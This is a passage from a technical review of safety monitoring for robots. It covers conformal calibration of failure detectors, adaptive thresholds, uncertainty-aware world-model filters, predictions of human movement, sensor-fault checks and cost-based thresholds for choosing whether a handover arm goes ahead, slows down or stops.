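| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | Yes |
| Band that varies over the run | 72% | 84% | Yes |
| Simpler threshold that varies over the run | 91% | 65% | No |

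Both thresholds with a guarantee missed more than a quarter of the failures. Their false-alarm rates were also too high, at 13% and 16% against targets that averaged 5.5%. One likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also reused their training runs for calibration, which the proof doesn't strictly permit.

Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds can only remove alarms, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but the detector may miss more failures. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger an alarm, the version with constant thresholds caught 93% of failures, but only 43% of successful runs finished without an alarm.

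Calibrating a failure detector on runs that look more like deployment can improve it. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the calibration data for one policy on a physical arm. With no other change, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose slightly from 0.41 to 0.45. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs used for scoring failed.

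Some designers relax the calibration procedure. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) track how the objects in a scene move relative to one another, so their system can detect a misplaced cup even when the arm's motion looks normal. They calibrate on successful demonstrations but omit the correction from n to n + 1, so they "treat the resulting level as approximate". The correction matters most when data are scarce. With ten runs and a 10% error rate, the corrected rule picks the tenth-lowest score, while the uncorrected rule picks the ninth and guarantees only 9/11 coverage, or 82%.

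In their tests, a nominal error rate of 5% led to alarms on 0.2–3% of normal steps, and a nominal rate of 99% led to alarms on only 10–15%. Part of the mismatch arises because the nominal rate applies to whole runs, while these figures count single steps. The detector still worked much better than its competitors, but its main results average over nominal rates from 80% to 95%, which would be far too high for a designer to choose if they were real false-alarm rates.

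### Calibration on dangerous runs

The same procedure can limit missed hazards if the scores come from dangerous runs, such as the spills Kim and colleagues recorded. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour nobody knows exactly. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft properties until they had 50 flights in which the sideways acceleration reached their safety limit of 0.5 g. The monitor had to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft reached that limit.

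The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with the stored examples. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. The threshold comes from the usual rank formula, but applied to the scores of the 50 unsafe flights. For a miss rate of at most 10%, it is the 46th smallest score. A new unsafe flight then has at least a 46/51 chance, or 90.2%, of triggering the alert in time.

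Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different datasets and tested it on 500 flights. Its average miss rate stayed below the permitted level. False alarms now had no guaranteed limit, so the researchers had to measure them separately.

Their guarantee assumes that the real aircraft comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Engineers could similarly have the handover arm make dangerous approaches to a mannequin's hand. The guarantee would then hold for mannequins, but Kidd and Spivey's braking tests give some reason to doubt that a system tuned on mannequins will recognise people in unusual clothing.

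### A threshold that adapts

A fixed threshold can't follow changing conditions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to adjust it during operation. Suppose the arm forecasts where a worker's hand will be at the next step and keeps clear of a zone around that point. One step later, the camera shows where the hand went. Let err be 1 if the hand left the zone and 0 if it stayed inside. The arm keeps a working error rate α_t, uses it to choose the size of the zone from past forecast errors, and updates it after each step:

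$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, each correct forecast raises the working rate by 0.01, which slightly shrinks the next zone, and each miss lowers the rate by 0.04, which enlarges the zone. Four correct forecasts cancel one miss, so the working rate holds steady only if one forecast in five is a miss.

The working rate can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the zone becomes infinite, the next step can't be a miss, and the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, every step is a miss and the rate falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

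$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Because the left side stays within fixed limits, the sum can't keep growing. Dividing by λT gives the bound that Gibbs and Candès proved:

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

If the working rate starts at 0.2, the right side is 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T. After 100 steps this is 0.17, so the share of misses could be anywhere from 3% to 37%. After 1,000 steps it is 0.017, so the share must lie between 18.3% and 21.7%. At 15 decisions a second, the arm takes about 7 seconds to reach 100 steps and 67 seconds to reach 1,000.

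A smaller λ gives steadier zones but a weaker bound. In experiments on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès used a λ of 0.005 and a target of 10%, which gives a slack of 181/T after T steps. After 1,000 steps, the slack is 18.1 percentage points, still larger than the target.

The bound holds whatever the data and however poor the forecasts. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the proof relies only on how the working rate responds to the sequence of hits and misses. An infinite zone on four steps and no zone on the fifth would therefore meet a 20% target as well as zones based on accurate forecasts.

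The robot must also find out after each step whether its forecast was right, which it can do for a hand the camera tracks but not for a worker the detector never found. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply the same update to learned safety values in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, and call the result a soft guarantee rather than a hard one.

### Errors in the dangerous seconds

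A long-run average can hide a burst of errors. Suppose a worker stands still beside the arm. Forty correct forecasts take less than three seconds and raise the working rate from 0.2 to 0.6, which shrinks the zone. If the worker then reaches out suddenly, up to 16 forecasts in a row could be wrong before the zone becomes infinite. Those forecasts take about a second, long enough for a hand to reach the gripper. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a method with bounds for shorter periods, but those bounds depend on how fast conditions change.

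Zhou and colleagues observed such clustering with fixed thresholds in simulated cruise control. Their filter corrected a learned driving policy, and its threshold came from a model that assumed the car in front would keep a constant speed. They set the threshold from 500 recorded steps, with a permitted error rate of 10%. In separate tests, the threshold held on 97% of single steps, but it never held for a whole 50-second episode in which the car in front braked and sped up again. This is weak evidence of clustering, since even independent errors at a 3% rate would spoil almost every run of 500 steps. The timing of the errors is stronger evidence, because about 97.5% of them came while the car in front was braking or accelerating, which it did for only 5 to 7.5 seconds of a full episode.

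Improving the forecast did more to solve this problem than improving the threshold. When the researchers later extended the model to cover three possible accelerations of the car in front, its largest error fell from about 0.4 to 0.0035. The error would then have stayed below the original threshold of 0.092 throughout all 120 episodes they inspected.

Their complete system also adjusted its margin based on recent errors, using rules that they say "do not inherit adaptive conformal validity". It kept the required following distance throughout 94.3% of 2,400 episodes, compared with 74.4% for a standard filter that relied on one model of the car. But a filter that guarded against eight models at once, with no conformal margin, kept the distance in 99.0%. In a smaller test of 180 episodes, a fixed margin chosen by trial and error did about as well as the adaptive one, with 162 safe episodes compared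 with 158 for the adaptive margin. The extra margin clearly helped, but the experiments don't show that conformal calibration was a better way to choose it.

### Navigation among pedestrians

The infinite zone that protects the long-run average can stop a robot from finishing its task. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for steering a robot through simulated crowds. In a crowd of eight people moving in all directions, a planner that used adaptive conformal inference repeatedly produced infinite zones. It reached its goal in 20% of trials and took 59 seconds on average. With a different update rule and a separate safety check on each planned path, the robot reached its goal in every trial and took 29 seconds, but it came too close to someone in 20% of trials, compared with 10% for the slower planner.

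In the main comparison, with ten trials for each setting, Guo and colleagues' method reached the goal at least 80% of the time with up to 12 pedestrians, and its collision rate never exceeded 10%. They proved a long-run bound on how often the robot gets closer to a person than it should. In terms of shares of the first T steps, it is

$$v \le \delta + r_T + m + u.$$

Here v is the share of steps on which the robot is too close, and δ is the target error rate. The slack r shrinks roughly as 1/log T, much more slowly than the 1/T rate of Gibbs and Candès. u is the share of steps on which no available action, including braking, passes the safety check, and m is the share on which the robot has lost track of a nearby pedestrian or never detected them.

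The robot can count the steps where no action passes, because it runs the check itself, but it can't count the pedestrians it never detected. If its camera misses a person in one of every ten steps, the bound rises by ten percentage points, while the zones it draws around the people it does detect stay the same size.

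## How can a robot notice that its own monitor is wrong?

A robot can look for errors in its monitor by comparing the monitor's output, or the predictions behind it, with another source, such as a second predictor, the next camera image, a person's movements or another sensor. These checks are indirect, since a robot that knew the truth wouldn't need a monitor. A mismatch is evidence of an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the monitor is right, because sources that share a fault will agree.

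### Disagreement between predictors

UNISafe, the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues, compares predictions from an ensemble, a set of networks used alongside the world model. Each network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random parameters. Training pushes them towards the same prediction in cases similar to many in the recordings, but their predictions usually differ in cases unlike any recorded.

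Some of the spread in a forecast is noise. Nobody can predict exactly how a dropped bracket will bounce, however many drops the training data contain, and a filter that treated every such case as unfamiliar would stop the robot needlessly. Each network therefore outputs a spread along with its forecast. UNISafe pools the forecasts, measures the entropy of the pool (how spread out it is) and subtracts the average entropy of the single forecasts. For two networks that predict one number, with the same spread σ and central forecasts a distance d apart, the result is

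$$u = \log 2 - \log\left(1 + e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the two forecasts of a bracket's position lie 4 cm apart. If each network gives a spread of 1 cm, u is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. If each gives a spread of 5 cm, u is only 0.08 for the same gap.

UNISafe then widens the definition of failure. With a limit u_max on disagreement and a scaling constant κ, the margin becomes

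$$\tilde{l} = \min\{\, l(z),\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u) \,\},$$

which is negative if the robot has failed or if the networks disagree by more than the limit. The usual recursion turns this margin into a safety value. The filter can then turn the robot back before it reaches a situation that the data don't cover, and the fallback policy learns to avoid such situations too.

The researchers set the limit by conformal prediction on recordings like the training data. This restricts how often familiar transitions count as failures, but not how many unfamiliar ones pass. In a simple driving test whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated limit and 43% with the limit raised by 0.3.

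In the block-pulling simulation, UNISafe cut failures to 20%:

| | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Basic latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without the correction for noise | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Leaving out the correction for noise prevented two more failures in 100 runs but left 20 more runs unfinished. UNISafe also did better than the basic filter on a physical arm when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse.

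The networks have to take the action as an input, as well as the state that the world model predicts. In the driving test, a method that rated only the predicted state recognised just 56% of unsafe states. The world model tends to replace an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one, as when it predicted that the toy car would jump out of the rectangle, so the predicted state can look normal even when the step that led to it was not.

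An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even in regions the training data cover. They also note that their ensemble is separate from the world model, so it may not reflect that model's uncertainty.

### A safety estimate that changes one step later

ACoFi, the filter of Huriot and colleagues, needs no ensemble. Before the robot acts, a network estimates the safety value of the proposed action. Call this estimate Q. One step later the robot has a new image, and it can work out a revised estimate R of the same quantity from the safety value of the state it has now reached. The score for that step is

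$$S = \max\{Q - R,\; 0\},$$

so only overestimates count. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into an allowance q, and the task policy's next action must satisfy

$$Q \ge q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\, l,$$

where γ is the discount factor, ε the filter's ordinary threshold and l the present margin.

Suppose the handover arm has a margin of 1, with γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.1. If its estimates have needed no downward revision, q is 0 and an action needs a value of 0.118 to pass. If q rises to 0.2, the action needs 0.318. After enough misses, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over, regardless of what the task policy proposes.

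Huriot and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed and steering. Over runs of about 600 steps, the learned safety value fell below the threshold on an average of 17.8 steps with no filter, 3.4 with a fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps and movable obstacles, the average number of unsafe steps was 287 with no filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at a target error rate of 20%. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and about 1.2 with either filter, so adapting the threshold added little to the work lost by using a filter.

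However, a step was counted as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, and the accuracy of that value is in doubt. The experiments show that ACoFi keeps the car in states to which the network assigns high safety values, but they are weaker evidence that the car hits fewer obstacles.

### What the robot predicted and what it then saw

Cao and Bansal use the camera more directly. At each step the world model predicts the next latent state. When the next image arrives, the encoder produces a latent state from it, and the distance between the two is the prediction error:

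$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert.$$

Adaptive conformal inference converts the recent errors into a radius. The filter then finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of its next prediction, and judges the proposed action by that value. If the arm's predicted state has a value of 0.4 but another state within the radius has a value of −0.1, the fallback policy takes over. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like the basic one.

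A radius that is too large would include latent states that correspond to no physical situation, so the researchers use recorded runs to set a maximum. The filter starts at that maximum because it has no errors to learn from yet, and it becomes less cautious as evidence of good predictions accumulates.

When Cao and Bansal simulated a car on a slippery patch, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its limit until the moment of collision. They mapped the disagreement over the car's positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the patch. Every network in the ensemble had learned from drives without the patch, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

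ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch because the revised estimates were no lower than the original ones, as if the car were getting safer. Both estimates came from a network trained inside the same faulty world model, so they agreed with each other even though both were wrong. The prediction error, by contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car moved further in one step than the model expected. This increased the radius, which reduced the lowest value within it, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

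#### The simulated arm

In the second test, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal first ran it with only the world model's ordinary errors. They then added a mismatch, either by changing the time each model step represents from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by feeding the model images that were two or four steps old.

With ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. With the added mismatch, it had the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi or the basic filter. UNISafe failed least often but left many runs unfinished, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled.

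Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished. Its fallback policy pulls the arm back to safety, and the task policy then has to resume from a position that was not in its training data. Cao and Bansal argue that this is the less serious error, because the robot can continue an unfinished run but can't undo toppling a vase. That is fair for a vase, but in a factory somebody will loosen the filter on an arm that often fails to finish, so unfinished runs matter for safety too.

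#### The 480 hardware runs

In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 120 recorded command sequences under each of four filters. Half of the sequences had originally failed, and a good filter would make those succeed without causing the rest to fail. A third of the sequences were ordinary, and another third contained a sudden jerk that threw the tomato out of the pan. In the remaining third, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second.

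All four filters rescued many of the ordinary failures. After a jerk, ACoFi and the basic filter rescued few, while UNISafe and the prediction-error filter still did well. With old images, the prediction-error filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that an old image leads to wrong predictions that still resemble the training data, so the predictions within an ensemble differ little.

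The commands in the hardware runs were fixed in advance, so the stalling seen in simulation couldn't recur, and the runs don't measure how often a working robot would fail to finish. The search takes about 40 milliseconds a step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but the arm makes 15 decisions a second, which allows 67 milliseconds for each.

#### How much the guarantee promises

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

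$$\text{share of steps with } e_t > \text{radius} \;\le\; \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T,$$

where α is the target error rate, the other two α's come from the calibration of the cap, and r shrinks as the run gets longer. On hardware they used 0.2 for α and 0.25 for both of the others. Over ten seconds, or 150 steps, r is 0.11. The theorem then promises, with 75% probability, that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of steps. That is close to no promise at all, and it concerns prediction errors, not injuries. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

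The filter is also reactive, as its designers say, becoming cautious only after a prediction has failed. If the handover arm picks up a housing heavier than any in its training data, the first few movements will reveal the mismatch, but that warning comes in time only if the arm makes those movements before it is next to a worker.

### Confidence in a model of people

The same idea works for predictions about people. Suppose the arm's monitor predicts that a worker will walk straight to her station. If she turns back for a dropped glove, the prediction is wrong, and so is the risk estimate computed from it.

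Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give the robot a running estimate of how far to trust such a model. The model assigns each possible move u a usefulness Q, which is high if the move serves the goal that the model ascribes to the person. The probability of the move is then

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}.$$

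Fisac and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the model, whereas economists and cognitive scientists interpret it as the person's rationality. In the model, a person with a large β almost always makes the most useful move. When β is zero, every move is equally likely, so the model doesn't help predict what the person will do.

Here is a case with three moves and two values of β (the figures are invented):

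| Worker's move | Usefulness | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards her station | 0 | 95.0% | 36.7% |
| Sideways | −1 | 4.7% | 33.2% |
| Towards the arm | −2 | 0.24% | 30.1% |

Suppose she has been walking as expected, and the robot is 99% sure that β = 3. It then gives a 0.5% chance that her next move is towards the arm. She makes that move anyway. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its belief in each β by the probability which that β gave to the move, and rescales the results to add up to one:

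$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0024}{0.99 \times 0.0024 + 0.01 \times 0.301} \approx 0.44.$$

One surprising step has reduced its confidence from 99% to 44%. Its estimate of the chance that she takes another step towards the arm rises from 0.5% to 17%. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision, so the robot must now avoid space it could use a moment earlier. If she walks on as the model predicts, confidence recovers and the robot can use that space again.

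The full method tracks about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations. It uses the risk at a path's riskiest moment as the risk of the whole path. This underestimates the risk, and the method relies on frequent replanning to correct the error.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always relied on the model and one that hardly relied on it. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive robot kept further away from them than the other two did and still arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

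So a robot that adjusts its trust can be both safer and faster than one with a fixed level of caution, at least for this task. But the method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot. Although that is reasonable for a small drone in a large room, it is false for a handover, where the worker reaches out in response to the arm.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier robots of this kind moved slowly because their predictions took so long, and handled at most two people. Lu and colleagues replace the full calculation with many random samples of a person's future path, which a graphics processor computes in parallel. This method is about 300 times as fast as an equivalent one on an ordinary processor. Their robot updates its predictions 125 times a second and has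 moved safely among several people with different goals. It also estimates each person's goal together with β, so it can distinguish a worker who has changed her destination from one whose movements don't fit any destination.

The method widens the space only after a tracked person moves in a way the model didn't predict. The robot gets no early warning if a worker walks exactly as predicted until she reaches under the gripper. It also gets none if the camera misses her, because it then has no movements to compare with the model.

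### Cheap checks on the sensors

Some errors are easier to catch at the sensor. In Cao and Bansal's runs, the robot could have detected the old images by checking their timestamps. If the camera timestamps each image at capture, the robot can reject images older than some limit. This check fails if the timestamp records when the image reached the computer, or if a frozen camera resends the same picture with a new timestamp.

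Blocked and damaged lenses are worth checking for because they degrade detection badly. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a sensor system for automated driving, tested a standard object detector and reported F1 scores of 0.74 with a clear lens, 0.59 with a broken lens and 0.34 with a lens partly covered by a leaf. The system's monitor is a classifier that checks the raw image for such faults, including dirt, ice, fogging and defects in the imaging chip, and can send its result to the modules that combine the sensors' data.

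*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) presents a simpler method, a detector for covered or tampered cameras that uses a small, bounded amount of arithmetic. It outputs a health signal that later processing can use, so a robot could decline to act on "no person found" when the lens is covered. Such checks can also miss problems, as happened in the crashes where Tesla's system didn't detect that its cameras had poor visibility.

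A second sensor can reveal faults that leave the camera image looking normal. Suppose the arm's camera detects nobody, while a laser scanner detects something the size of a leg a metre away. At least one of them is wrong, though the robot can't tell which from this comparison alone. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) represents the perception system as a graph, with modules as nodes and a consistency test on each edge. A test may compare two outputs, or check one module's input for something impossible, such as a laser scan in which many points coincide. The pattern of failed tests then helps narrow down which module is faulty. In one of the paper's examples, the tests can identify the faulty module only if there is just one fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends these graphs with probabilistic and learned methods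 and reports negligible computational overhead.

Comparing sensors works best when they fail for different reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults by sensor. Dust on a camera's imaging chip makes fixed dark spots. A laser scanner loses returns from wet ground, which absorbs the beam, and from dark materials that reflect too little of it. Still, both sensors might miss a worker in black overalls against a dark rack.

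The wax experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much a different kind of sensor can add. They used two world models, one camera-only and one with infrared, to predict whether a sequence of movements would overheat the wax. Both were usually right, but when they disagreed, the camera-only model was right only 6.5% of the time. Most of its errors in those cases were false predictions of overheating. An ensemble of camera-only models might have agreed on those errors, since none of them would have measured the heat.

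### Errors that none of these signals reveal

Most of these comparisons cover only one step, but a safety value depends on long chains of predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied how ensemble disagreement changes along such chains. They trained world models of a widely used type on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and added an ensemble of five predictors. The world model then predicted 50 steps ahead without any new images. The researchers ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body's predicted positions with the simulated ones.

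When a chain of predictions began in an unfamiliar state, the predictors' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even though the position error kept growing. The world model seemed to drift back towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree, while the simulated body went somewhere else. It also predicted more reward than the actions earned in the simulator.

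UNISafe has a partial defence because its safety value keeps the worst moment of a chain, so a brief early spike in disagreement still counts if it crosses the limit. But when Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

Giving the models a new image at every step corrected the drift, and their predictions from familiar states stayed accurate. This suggests that the one-step error used by Cao and Bansal could also stay small while long chains of predictions go wrong. A safety value learned from such chains may be too high even in a state where the robot's one-step predictions are excellent. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates won't solve this and that the world models have to change. Their evidence for the cause of the drift is tentative because it comes largely from plots of the models' predicted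 paths, but they measured the gap between disagreement and error directly.

An encoder that discards information about the hazard causes a more basic failure. Mootz and colleagues prove that if two situations have the same latent state, any filter that uses only that state and the proposed action must treat the same action alike in both. The proof also covers a filter that monitors the world model's error. In their maze, moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes, so no signal computed from that state could have shown where the block was.

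Engineers can look for this defect before deployment, using recorded transitions with safety labels. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe transitions that share a cell with a dangerous one. The share was 96–97% with the ordinary world model and 44–46% with the separate encoder trained on safety labels. A high share means the encoder may be giving similar representations to situations that the filter has to distinguish.

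The robot can't run this test on its current situation, because it has no safety label for it. Suppose the handover arm's encoder leaves a worker crouching beside a rack out of its representation of the scene. The predictors agree on the next state, nothing prompts a revision of the safety estimate, and the next image matches the prediction almost exactly. The lens is clean, the timestamp is fresh, and the model of people has no one to track, so none of these checks reveals the error. A laser scanner at floor level might still detect her, if her overalls aren't too dark to reflect the beam.

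## How much should doubt about the monitor change what the robot does?

Suppose the handover arm has detected a run of prediction errors and estimates a one in five chance that its monitor understates the danger. How much that should change its next move depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold that costs imply

We count a stop as a loss of 1, for the lost time, and a collision as a loss of 1,000 (the arm's figures in this section are invented). If going ahead has probability p of causing a collision, its average loss is 1,000p, so stopping is better when p exceeds 0.1%. The 5% threshold in the earlier control cycle would be right only if a collision were 20 times as bad as a stop.

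Now suppose the monitor outputs a risk of 0.05%. At face value, going ahead costs 0.5, and the arm should carry on. But if there is a one in five chance that the true risk is ten times as high, the average risk is

$$0.8 \times 0.05\% + 0.2 \times 0.5\% = 0.14\%.$$

Going ahead then has an expected loss of 1.4, so the arm should stop. Most of the 0.14% comes from the less likely case, and any chance of that case above one in nine would have been enough to make stopping the better choice.

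Doubts in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose the arm also assigns a one in five chance to the monitor overstating the risk tenfold. The average risk falls only to 0.131%, because a tenfold understatement leaves out 0.45 percentage points of risk, while a tenfold overstatement adds only 0.045.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out the general rule of forming beliefs about the unknown quantity, averaging each action's loss over them, and taking the action with the lowest average. It also notes that this action is optimal only relative to those beliefs, which may not match reality. Someone has to supply these beliefs, including the arm's "one in five".

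### When doubt alone changes nothing

Compare two arms. The first knows that the risk is 0.05%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 0.41%. The second arm is far less certain, but its average risk is also 0.05%, and going ahead costs it the same:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 4.1 = 0.5.$$

Both arms should go ahead. The expected harm from going ahead is proportional to the risk, so only the average risk matters for a single choice between going and stopping. A designer who makes a robot stop whenever it is uncertain, whatever the average risk, adds stops that the expected harm doesn't justify.

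Three things can make the second arm's doubt matter after all.

The designers may have set a limit on the risk itself, for example by requiring the arm to be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.1%. The second arm can't go ahead under this rule, because it is only 90% sure. An arm that knew the risk was 0.09% could go ahead, even though its average risk is nearly twice the second arm's.

The arm may also be able to look again. Suppose it can hold still while a second camera determines whether the risk is 0.01% or 0.41%. It would then go ahead in the first case, with an expected loss of 0.1, and stop in the second, with a loss of 1. The average loss is then 0.19 instead of 0.5, so the second look is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.31. A second look is worth nothing to the arm that knows its risk. The same is true for an arm that is unsure whether the risk is 0.02% or 0.08%, because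 both are below the threshold and the answer wouldn't change what it does.

In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) tested this idea on simulated walking robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each damaged robot tried two fairly safe terrains before its planner judged the hazardous ones. For a four-legged robot, the two trials raised the planner's score on a standard measure of how well it ranked the hazards from 0.67 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trying every hazard four times gave a similar ranking but caused roughly 16 to 18 falls per robot, compared with fewer than 0.1 during the two trials.

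Finally, many robots may share one error. Suppose a fleet of arms makes 1,000 approaches, each with the second arm's doubt. The expected number of collisions is 0.5 whether each arm's monitor errs independently or all the arms run the same faulty detector. The spread is very different:

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one collision | 39% | 18% |
| Three or more collisions | 1.4% | 7.8% |

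The shared error makes both a clean record and a disaster more likely. If three injuries are more than three times as bad as one, for instance because they would shut the factory, the average understates the harm from the shared error. But an engineer needs to investigate the detector only once to settle the question for every arm, so the second look is worth up to 310 to this fleet.

### The value of slowing down

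So far the arm could only go or stop. Suppose it can also slow down, at a cost of 0.2 in lost time, and that a collision at the lower speed costs 100 instead of 1,000. The average costs are then:

| Risk of collision | Go ahead | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.14% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2% | 20 | 2.2 | 1 |

Slowing down minimizes expected loss when the risk is between about 0.02% and 0.8%. In the first example, the arm should therefore slow down whether the true risk is the monitor's 0.05% or 0.5%, even if it can't tell which. That doubt would matter if the arm could only stop or go, but resolving it now wouldn't change what the arm should do, so a second check would have no value.

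Slowing down reduces harm because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. If harm were proportional to energy, the arm would have to slow to about a third of its speed to cut the harm tenfold. But harm also depends on where the arm hits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, says that the arm can safely move faster when it might hit someone's chest than when it might hit their face, but that most industrial installations don't sense such differences and adapt to them. A robot that relies on worst-case limits protects people well but is considerably slower.

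The time lost by slowing down is easier to measure than the harm from an injury. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), researchers recorded laser scans and robot movements while a robot made ten motors with workers nearby, then replayed the recordings under different safety strategies and added up the downtime each one caused.

There is a general formula for the two thresholds, which Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, takes from work by Yao on three-way decisions. Write c for an action's cost when the situation is safe and h for its cost when it is dangerous. In terms of risk, the middle action is best between

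$$p_1 = \frac{c_{\text{slow}} - c_{\text{go}}}{(c_{\text{slow}} - c_{\text{go}}) + (h_{\text{go}} - h_{\text{slow}})} \quad \text{and} \quad p_2 = \frac{c_{\text{stop}} - c_{\text{slow}}}{(c_{\text{stop}} - c_{\text{slow}}) + (h_{\text{slow}} - h_{\text{stop}})}.$$

For the arm, p₁ is 0.2/900, or 0.022%, and p₂ is 0.8/100, or 0.8%. If the loss from slowing down were greater than 0.9, p₁ would exceed p₂ and slowing down would not be the best choice at any level of risk.

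Derner applies the formula to robots that take spoken or written instructions through a language model. The middle action is to ask the person a question, which also serves as a second look. For an unsafe instruction, the penalty is 20 for executing it, 2 for asking about it and 0 for refusing it. For a clear instruction, the penalties are 0, 1 and 4. If every instruction is either unsafe or clear, the robot should execute one only when it is at least 94.7% sure that it is clear, and refuse when it is less than 40% sure. In tests on household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and across all the tests it executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The tests covered only decisions about text, not robot movement. In two new settings, including a factory cell, the method had a significantly lower penalty in only half of the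 comparisons.

More options also help when the robot must keep risk within a limit. In Iqbal and Kumar's simulations, each damaged robot could take one of three routes or decline the mission. They calibrated every planner to choose an unsuitable route on at most 5% of missions on average. One planner was trained to predict the best route, and declined the mission when its confidence in that route was too low. Others were trained to predict the outcome of each route, so they could switch to a safer one. Switching routes reduced declined missions from about 32% to 7–8% on a four-legged robot, and from 57% to 35–36% on a humanoid. Training the first planner with a penalty for unsuitable routes achieved much of the same improvement, but the best penalty changed with the risk limit.

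For the handover arm, this suggests that the monitor should output a risk for each available action. A verdict on the proposed action alone can show that full speed is too dangerous, but not whether half speed would be acceptable.

### Can the arm rely on numbers this small?

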